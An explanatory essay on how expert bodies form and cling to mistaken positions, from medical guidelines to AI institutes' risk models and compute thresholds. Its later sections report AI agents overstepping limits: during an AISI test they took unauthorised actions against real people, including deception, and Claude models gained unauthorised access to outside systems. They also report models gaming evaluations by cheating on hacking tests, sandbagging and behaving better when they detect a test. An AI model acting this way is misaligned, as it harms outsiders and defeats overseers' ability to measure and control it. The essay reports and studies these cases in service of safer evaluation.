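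By the time 25 countries recommend the test, their recommendations still rest on the evidence of the first two committees, or of whichever pair first agreed, even though 25 groups of experts appear to have examined it independently. If all 25 had shared their evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. Because they copy, they are wrong about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of a single committee deciding alone.

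Putting the best-informed committee first makes this worse. If its evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second committee should defer to it immediately, and the whole series then depends on a single judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least informed to decide first, though they admit this is unlikely to happen by itself. They also suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

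The paper's medical example is the removal of children's tonsils, which doctors did more or less routinely for decades without controlled studies to support it. A British committee called the operation a "routine prophylactic ritual for no particular reason and with no particular result". In 1938 some parts of England had half the national rate and others had three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except local medical opinion. We would expect this pattern if doctors in each area were copying their neighbours. But doctors may also have had other reasons to conform, and the paper acknowledges that real cases usually have a mixture of causes.

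In theory, cascades are easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. A single public finding, even one slightly weaker than each committee's private evidence, is enough to make the next committee consult its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 decision-makers whose private evidence is 75% reliable end up in the right cascade 81% of the time if there are no public findings. An average of ten public findings over the whole series raises this to 98%.

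People in experiments are harder to shift. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews studies in which volunteers took turns guessing something, such as the main colour of the marbles in a bag, after privately seeing a few of the marbles and hearing earlier guesses. As the theory predicts, the groups made poor use of the information they had. Some volunteers stuck to their own evidence when they should have followed the crowd, which helped the people who guessed after them. But volunteers also gave too much weight to guesses made late in a cascade, and when experimenters gave someone evidence strong enough to break the cascade, it sometimes continued anyway.

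Cascades therefore explain well how a belief can become universal on very little evidence, as the 5-micron line did when it was copied from one guideline to another, but they don't explain well why a belief survives for decades after strong evidence against it is public. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with other causes of conformity, such as penalties for dissent, which do not weaken when new information arrives. When a scientific body keeps a position long after the evidence has changed, a cause of this second kind is probably also involved.

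### Giving up too early

Even when experts share all their evidence instead of copying each other's decisions, they can settle on a wrong answer if they also choose what to study next. Zollman found this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are considering a new treatment that is better than the old one. At the start, they think the chance that it is better is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each researcher uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two try the new one. By bad luck, both get slightly disappointing results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. The chance that both get such results is 16%.

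The four then meet and share their results. Two disappointing results multiply everyone's odds by 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Every estimate is now below 50%, so all four researchers use the old treatment. Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so they never find out they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other disappointing result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%. She would have run another experiment and might have discovered the truth.

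Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. In some groups all the researchers saw one another's results, while in others they were arranged in a ring and each saw only the results of their two neighbours. The rings were slower but reached the right answer more often. When a researcher in a ring happened to get poor results from the better treatment, only the neighbours saw them, and other members kept testing that treatment.

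Many philosophers took this to mean that scientists might do better if they talked less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the benefit nearly always disappears. In Zollman's original version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one only 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and to nothing at 52.5%.

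Larger groups did not need limited communication either. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20, and few people would make patients wait almost a hundred times longer for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

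Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and options that are nearly equal. Even then, it is better to have some researchers keep testing the less popular idea, or have the whole field agree on how much data it needs before dropping an idea, than to hide results. They also point to related models in which better-connected groups do better when some participants only want to persuade others of their own view.

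It is hard to say how many real committees fall within this narrow range. Research on diet and heart disease plausibly does, since the effects are small and few large trials exist. Rosenstock and colleagues are doubtful about applying such simple models to real science at all.

The favourite historical example of experts settling on a wrong answer has also turned out to be a bad one. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid and stress. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that the main cause was a bacterium, and they later won a Nobel Prize for this work. The usual story is that doctors took the bacterial theory seriously until 1954, when a prominent specialist called Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. Palmer's method could not detect the right kind of bacteria, but according to this story, his result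 was so influential that everyone gave up looking.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, whereas 145 mentioned acid. The search covered one database and could have missed some work, but the difference is so large that Palmer's study can hardly have been what made researchers abandon the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Meanwhile, surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid often helped, which gave doctors little reason to look for another cause.

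Radomski and colleagues add that a whole scientific community rarely abandons a good theory. Usually some researchers keep defending it, which leads to a public controversy. This is less reassuring about authoritative bodies than about science, because a divided field can still have an official position, as happened with airborne transmission.

Keeping rival ideas alive also has a drawback. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out that anything that prevents a field from settling on the wrong theory too soon may also delay its agreement on the right one. In a 2025 review, Zollman similarly argues that diversity of opinion helps groups with hard problems but is of little use when individuals could solve the problem alone.

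### How quickly advice goes out of date

The models show that groups of experts can settle on a wrong answer, but not how often they do. Medicine has the best measurements of this, although each covers only part of the problem.

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) examined 17 of this US government agency's guidelines, all still in circulation. The team surveyed the 170 experts who had written them, 71% of whom replied, and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion about the last.

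They estimated that about half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years. Because 10% already are after 3.6 years, they recommended checking every guideline every three years. The agency's own report on the project (AHRQ, 2002) listed the seven guidelines that were obsolete enough to withdraw, including its advice on depression, heart failure and unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack).

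These figures measure how soon a guideline needs updating, not how long a body then takes to update it. They do show that sound guidelines can go out of date quickly, so a body that reviews its advice every ten years will give out a good deal of obsolete advice even if nobody on its committees is stubborn.

### How often tests overturn standard practice

*A decade of reversal* (2013), by Prasad and colleagues, covered every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. According to HealthDay, 363 of these articles tested an existing medical practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 of them (40.2%), supported it in 138 (38.0%), and did neither in the rest.

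The 40% figure probably overstates how much of medicine does not work, because researchers prefer to test practices they already doubt and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results. Suppose there are 1,000 standard practices, of which 100 are useless. If researchers test 40 of the useless ones and 60 of the 900 good ones, they will overturn 40% of the practices they test, though only 10% of all practices are useless. Still, 146 reversals in a single journal in ten years is a lot, and each involved a practice that doctors were using in ordinary care.

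### How long people defend refuted claims

In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis studied how scientific articles cite famous claims after they have been refuted. In 1993 two large observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had around 40% less heart disease. In January 2000 HOPE, a large randomised trial, found no benefit, and in 2004 a pooled analysis of trials found that high doses slightly increased deaths. Tatsioni and colleagues read samples of articles citing the 1993 studies and judged whether each was favourable to vitamin E. They did the same for two other refuted claims.

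| Claim | When large trials contradicted it | Year of the citing articles | Share still favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 2000 | 1997 | 77.4% |
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 2000 | 2001 | 57.1% |
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 2000 | 2005 | 50.0% |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1994–1996 | 2006 | 62.5% |
| Oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease | 2004 | 2006 | 61.7% |

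A decade after trials had found that beta-carotene either had no benefit or increased lung cancer, most articles that cited the original paper still supported its claim and ignored the trials. Supporters of vitamin E and oestrogen did address the contrary evidence, for instance by arguing that the trials had used the wrong doses or the wrong patients. Some of those arguments may have been reasonable, and the timing hypothesis about hormones began as a similar argument.

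Tatsioni and colleagues warn that their samples contain too many believers, since people who have given up on a claim tend to stop citing the paper that made it. By 2006 the vitamin E studies were getting 20% of their peak citations, while other articles from the same year and journal were still getting 55% of theirs. Many researchers had apparently changed their minds without writing about it. Among articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial, 41.4% were unfavourable to vitamin E.

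The official bodies did rather well here. By 2007 no practice guideline recommended vitamin E, beta-carotene or oestrogen for these purposes, but many specialists were still defending them in their own journals. All the 2006 articles on beta-carotene, and 96% of those on oestrogen, appeared in specialty journals. A committee made up only of these specialists might have been slower to change.

Even proof of fraud may not stop people from citing a study. Hu, who works on research integrity for the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes one such case in an August 2026 essay. A journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease in 2008 because the data were false. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other works were still citing it with approval, and almost none mentioned the retraction.

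Senior scientists may also discourage new ideas simply by being there. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published roughly 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field, but it does not show that the leader had been wrong, since a field can benefit from new ideas even if the old ones were sound.

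### The case for stubbornness

Studying only famous failures makes experts look much worse than they are. Historians write about the doctors who ignored Warren and Marshall, but rarely about a committee that correctly rejected a hundred bad objections to its advice. Most people who think they have refuted an established scientific position are wrong, and a body that changed its mind whenever someone made a good case would be wrong more often than it is now.

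Even highly cited research is often unreliable. *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong* (Goldacre, 2017) describes John Ioannidis's review of 49 clinical papers, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported that a treatment worked. By 2005, later research had confirmed only about half of the 45 and contradicted seven.

Stubbornness can sometimes protect patients, as it could have with vitamin E. By 1996, two large observational studies and a randomised trial of 2,002 patients supported taking it to prevent heart disease. The trial reported 47% fewer heart attacks and similar events. This evidence could easily have persuaded a guideline committee to recommend vitamin E. A committee that waited four more years would have avoided that mistake, because the HOPE trial found no benefit.

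Waiting before acting on a convincing challenge can protect a scientific body from many mistakes. Suppose that a body receives 1,000 serious challenges to its positions and that 50 of them (5%) are correct. Its reviewers are fairly good, and are convinced by 80% of the correct challenges but only 10% of the mistaken ones. That makes 40 correct challenges and 95 mistaken ones. If the body changed its position every time its reviewers were convinced, about 70% of those changes would be mistakes.

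Now suppose the body sends those 135 challenges to a second, independent review of the same quality. About 32 of the correct ones and 9 or 10 of the mistaken ones pass, so 77% of those that pass are correct. The body has avoided around 85 mistakes, but it has wrongly rejected 18 of the 50 correct challenges and delayed accepting the other 32. In many fields, avoiding that many mistakes would be worth the wrong rejections and the delay.

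This is a strong argument against changing an official position too quickly, but it does not excuse most of the failures in the medical cases. The 5% applies only to challenges that nobody has examined yet, and in the example a single decent review raised it to 30%. A body that dismisses its critics because critics are usually wrong has skipped that review. A competent review would have caught the 5-micron error, no matter how many of the WHO's other critics were cranks.

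The second review also has to be independent. If the same committee rereads the same papers, it will probably repeat its errors, and most of the improvement from 30% to 77% will disappear.

A stubborn body also keeps whatever it happened to believe first, however weak the original evidence was, as happened with dietary fat and droplet transmission. A body should hold a position only as firmly as the evidence warrants, so it should need much less evidence to drop a belief it had no good reason to adopt.

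A body that has finished the first review and is waiting for the second knows there is a 30% chance that its critics are right. That is reason enough to say so and to recommend any easy precaution, even though it may be too soon to change its position.

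## How an AI institute's risk model is built, and where it can harden

Doctors eventually learned they had been wrong about peanuts and hormones because researchers could run trials and count the allergies and heart attacks. AI institutes cannot do this for the harms that worry them most. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model of flood risk can be checked against flood records. The AI catastrophes that institutes try to anticipate have not happened, and waiting for one to test a risk model would defeat the model's purpose. A bad assumption in the model can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

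A risk model is a chain of seven steps. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new AI system would help criminals attack hospitals.

1. **Harm scenario:** criminals use the system to shut down a hospital's network and demand a ransom.
2. **Ability taken as its sign:** staff decide that a dangerous system would have to be good at getting through a network's defences by itself.
3. **Test task:** they build a simulated network and hide a piece of data in it for the system to find.
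4. **Elicitation:** they give the system tools and computing time to bring out the most it can do.
5. **Score:** it finds the data in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%.
6. **Threshold:** the institute had decided in advance that 50% would trigger a warning.
7. **Public conclusion:** the institute announces that the system poses no serious risk to hospitals.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the probability that all seven are sound is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The conclusion may still be true if a step is unsound, but then the institute has no good reason to believe it.

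### The scenario and its warning sign

If the danger begins when criminals get hold of the system, as the hospital scenario assumes, testing before release makes sense. But in October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. A test just before release comes too late to prevent damage that a system does inside the company building it.

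An institute also has to guess which systems are worth testing. In October 2024 AISI said it had concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose systems. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but a specialised biology model could be dangerous even if it were useless at everything else. AISI has since widened its work, and in October 2026 it published research on open-weight protein models and on whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from published papers.

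No institute can test every scenario, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk estimates are minimums. A minimum is useful for deciding which danger to tackle first, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

The second step assumes that a particular ability is a good sign of the harm, but the harm also depends on who wants to use the ability and how well the targets defend themselves. One method that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore estimates how often people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete every stage, and how much damage they would do.

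The middle part of that calculation often treats the stages of an attack as independent, which is a serious error. Suppose an attack has five stages, and staff think there is a 50% chance that a new system can handle each one. If the stages are independent, the chance that it can handle all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if one underlying skill determines success at every stage, the chance is 50%, which is 16 times as high. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Dropping the assumption is hard, because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related.

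### The test and the score

A test task is supposed to resemble the real task. Most AI tests are simplified so that researchers can repeat them and compare systems, while real attackers face defenders who react. AISI's "cyber ranges" (simulated computer networks) are more realistic than written questions, but a system may still recognise that it is in a simulation. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent (an AI system that works through many steps by itself) had identified the institute by name from inside a sealed-off test environment, despite AISI's measures to prevent this. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

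Testers who rely on elicitation assume that they tried at least as hard as a determined outsider would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a system has an ability, so test results set a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure is much weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability. Suppose a system solves a task on 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, but someone who makes 50 attempts will see at least one success 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

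AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changed both its measured ability and how fast AI seemed to be improving. An institute that keeps an old limit to compare results from year to year may therefore get the trend wrong. Systems might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this.

The score might also measure the wrong thing. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A system that finds a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. A test can also become too easy, because once two systems have beaten it, it cannot show which of them is more dangerous. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built.

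Institutes still have good reasons to keep a flawed test, because replacing it interrupts a series of results and other institutes may be using the same software. Jackson and colleagues note that the basic structure of a risk model is hard to change once modellers have chosen it. This is how lock-in begins, where a position persists because rules, tools, careers or reputations now depend on it. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are, so that staff can see which assumptions a new finding undermines. They also recommend building several risk models with different structures, because disagreements between the models show which assumptions matter most.

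### From a threshold to a public conclusion

An institute that sets a threshold assumes that results below it are tolerable. In the hospital example, a success rate of 30% is well below the institute's limit of 50% for a single attempt. But a gang that attacked four similar hospitals would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting into at least one.

Many real thresholds are not numerical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use weapons of mass destruction. Jackson and colleagues think phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Two competent teams could disagree about whether the same results show that a system has crossed the threshold.

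The public conclusion assumes that the institute or company looked in the right places. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious.

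The second search is much better evidence than the first, though it could still have missed incidents that the automated scan didn't flag. Anthropic described its methods clearly, but such details rarely reach the public, and "we searched these records and found three incidents" easily becomes "there were three incidents".

### Computing power as a legal threshold

Some laws set a threshold for the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. They count basic arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is:

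training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

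Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is only an indirect sign of danger. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It uses computing power to identify the models most likely to have dangerous abilities, which assumes that the most capable models take the most computing power to train.

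That assumption now looks doubtful. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's statement that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

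But another participant in that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's very strongest models being above the threshold. If they are, SB 53 still covers the models that probably matter most but misses others that are also highly capable.

California's assumption was easier to defend when the state adopted it in September 2025. Six months earlier, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). Legislators could reasonably have expected the leading models to cross the threshold soon. They also had little way to check, because AI companies usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder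 Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude needed.

A fixed computing threshold lets more capable models through as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year, which is below even the EU's threshold. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because ordinary developers can afford to exceed a threshold that lawmakers meant for a few leading companies.

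The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

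California's threshold is harder to change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change the threshold. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than a year after Kaplan's statement. SB 53 also gives officials no power to designate a model below the threshold in the meantime.

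President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California put the same threshold into law eight months later. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere, so other governments may copy the threshold too. Unlike the 5-micron line between droplets and aerosols, it at least has a documented origin and a scheduled review.

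Anthropic supported SB 53 but, according to 凤凰网, described its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

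A different single number might fail in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies could set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan replied that loss leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems through trial and reward. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more second-stage training, which might create new risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with other measures, including how well it can evade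 monitoring and its share of the work of building new AI systems.

### AISI's July 2026 testing incident

Institutes also make assumptions about the safety of their own tests. To measure the most that models could do, AISI used to give agents open internet access during hacking tests, so that they could download the same tools as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and later admitted in its *Incident Report* that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

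Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 test runs went beyond their task and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, including attempts to deceive them. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team was alerted to unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because no system was monitoring the test itself for this kind of behaviour. Investigators found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it, and that human vigilance, rather than a reliable technical barrier, had prevented worse outcomes.

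Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) dates AISI's public report to 4 August, a week after the discovery. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident. On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. By then AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them.

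AISI has accepted that it updated late, though the length of the delay is hard to establish. Its April finding that an agent had identified the institute showed that agents could discover what their testers wanted to hide. On 21 July, a week before the discovery, it published its finding that models cheated in all its hacking tests. Neither finding showed that an agent would act against outsiders, but together they were a good reason to reconsider unrestricted internet access, and reconsidering it would have been easy. If the April finding should have prompted AISI to do so, the delay was about three months.

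The incident also exposed a second assumption. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an instruction might not have been enough. The team recreated the situation in a simulation and added an explicit prohibition to the model's summary of its earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 still carried on in 3 of 25 trials. The team notes that such rules would normally appear in the main instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

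AISI's correction was far better than the WHO's on airborne transmission. AISI issued it within a week, explained what it had got wrong, and told other testers how to avoid the same mistake. But AISI had an advantage, because a security alert made the error obvious. If a test had failed to measure an important danger, nothing would have alerted the staff. Outsiders are also unlikely to challenge a working assumption like this one, because it concerns how an institute runs its own tests.

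### What 122 runs can show

The agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run had the same 8.2% chance, independently of the others, the probability of seeing nothing wrong in twenty runs would be:

(1 − 10/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.18

An institute that ran the test twenty times would therefore have about an 18% chance of concluding that the behaviour did not occur. It would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

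These runs did not all have the same chance of going wrong, however, because AISI was testing seven different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs out of scope | Rate | Chance of seeing none in twenty independent runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 56% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Not known |

The average of 8.2% is misleading for every model. Twenty runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem in Mythos 5, but would probably have missed it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for the other five models is only weakly reassuring. Even if they went out of scope 5% of the time, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no out-of-scope run in 44 independent runs, and each of those models had only about nine runs on average.

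The runs could also affect one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages and other material online, which later agents discovered and used. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI counted came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Some runs had an error in their instructions that made the task look impossible to complete within scope. Runs that share such an error are likely to go wrong together.

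Links between runs make a small test even less reliable. In the extreme case, where twenty runs all go wrong together or not at all, they are no more informative than one run. The chance of seeing no failures would then be about 92% instead of 18%. The true figure lies between these two, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly the runs influenced one another. Testers can reduce the problem by giving every run a fresh environment and preventing agents from leaving anything behind.

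### Which risk model is mistaken?

The July incident strengthened the argument that institutes underrate what AI systems might do without being asked. Most tests of dangerous abilities measure what a person could do with a system's help. No criminal was involved in this incident, and AISI concluded that harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside research organisations. The criticism applies less to AISI, which already studied loss of control, than to its American counterpart, CAISI, which focuses on demonstrable risks.

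In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models compared often went ahead with the unauthorised behaviour even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave during a long and difficult task.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, argued that the evidence was weak for one kind of autonomous danger: scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. The paper compared research on scheming to research in the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. Much of the evidence from the ape research consisted of striking anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been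 imitating his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including too few control conditions, unclear theories, and descriptions that credited models with human motives.

The July incident answers part of this criticism. The agents acted on the real internet, and nobody had designed the test to tempt them into deception. AISI's follow-up also used the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues wanted, including changes to what the models knew and a set of 100 simulated scenarios. But the incident is poor evidence of scheming. The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had given them and showed no sign of a secret long-term goal, and AISI could not be sure whether they understood that the people were real. The evidence for scheming could have been weak in 2025 and institutes could still have paid too little attention to unauthorised behaviour.

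Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. They think a model's abilities are a poor guide to the harm it will do, which depends on how people use it and what defences are in place. A model that writes a convincing email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they think email filters are a better place to stop fraud. They would have institutes put less effort into predicting catastrophe and more into making society resilient to many kinds of failure.

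Both sides can find support in the July incident. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, ordinary defences worked, because a person reviewing the agents' work became suspicious and refused to approve it. But their argument also relies on organisations being careful about how much freedom they give untested systems. AISI knows more about these dangers than almost anyone, yet it gave the agents unrestricted internet access with no dedicated monitoring. A company under pressure to cut costs might well be less careful.

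The dispute affects what an institute should measure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it should spend more time studying hospitals, banks and other likely targets. If autonomous behaviour is the neglected danger, it should spend more time watching what agents do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. Institutes should do some of this monitoring even if they largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, because monitoring a test is a small burden compared with the damage an unmonitored agent could do.

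It is harder to tell whether the danger is growing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in these simulations. Possible reasons include better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised action more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a model behaves better because it recognises tests, its test results could keep improving while its behaviour in real use stays the same.

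## Who controls access and publication

AISI admitted its July mistake within a week and then studied what had gone wrong. It could do this because it had access to the models and could recreate the situation in a simulation, it was free to publish an embarrassing report, and its remit covered AI systems that act without permission. An institute that loses its access to models, its freedom to publish or its remit can stay wrong, however open-minded its staff are. All three depend partly on developers and politicians, who interfered with each of them in 2025 and 2026.

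### Early access to new models

AISI cannot compel companies to share new models, so it relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 it became clear that it also relies on the White House's. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and because the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

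On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories. The real interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the first of two times in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

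The second time concerned Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could use these models after their release like any other customer. But customers get a model with its misuse filters switched on, which makes it hard to measure the model's full capabilities. Criminals may also already be exploiting any flaw that AISI finds after release. The problem was worse with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to selected American organisations.

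The American request had a reasonable purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws endangers government networks until somebody fixes those flaws, so it makes sense to give defenders a few weeks' head start. That justifies early testing by American agencies, but it justifies making AISI wait only if officials feared that AISI would leak the models or its findings. Otherwise the two governments would do better to test at the same time, because if each team misses 30% of serious flaws, and they miss them independently, only 9% will get past both.

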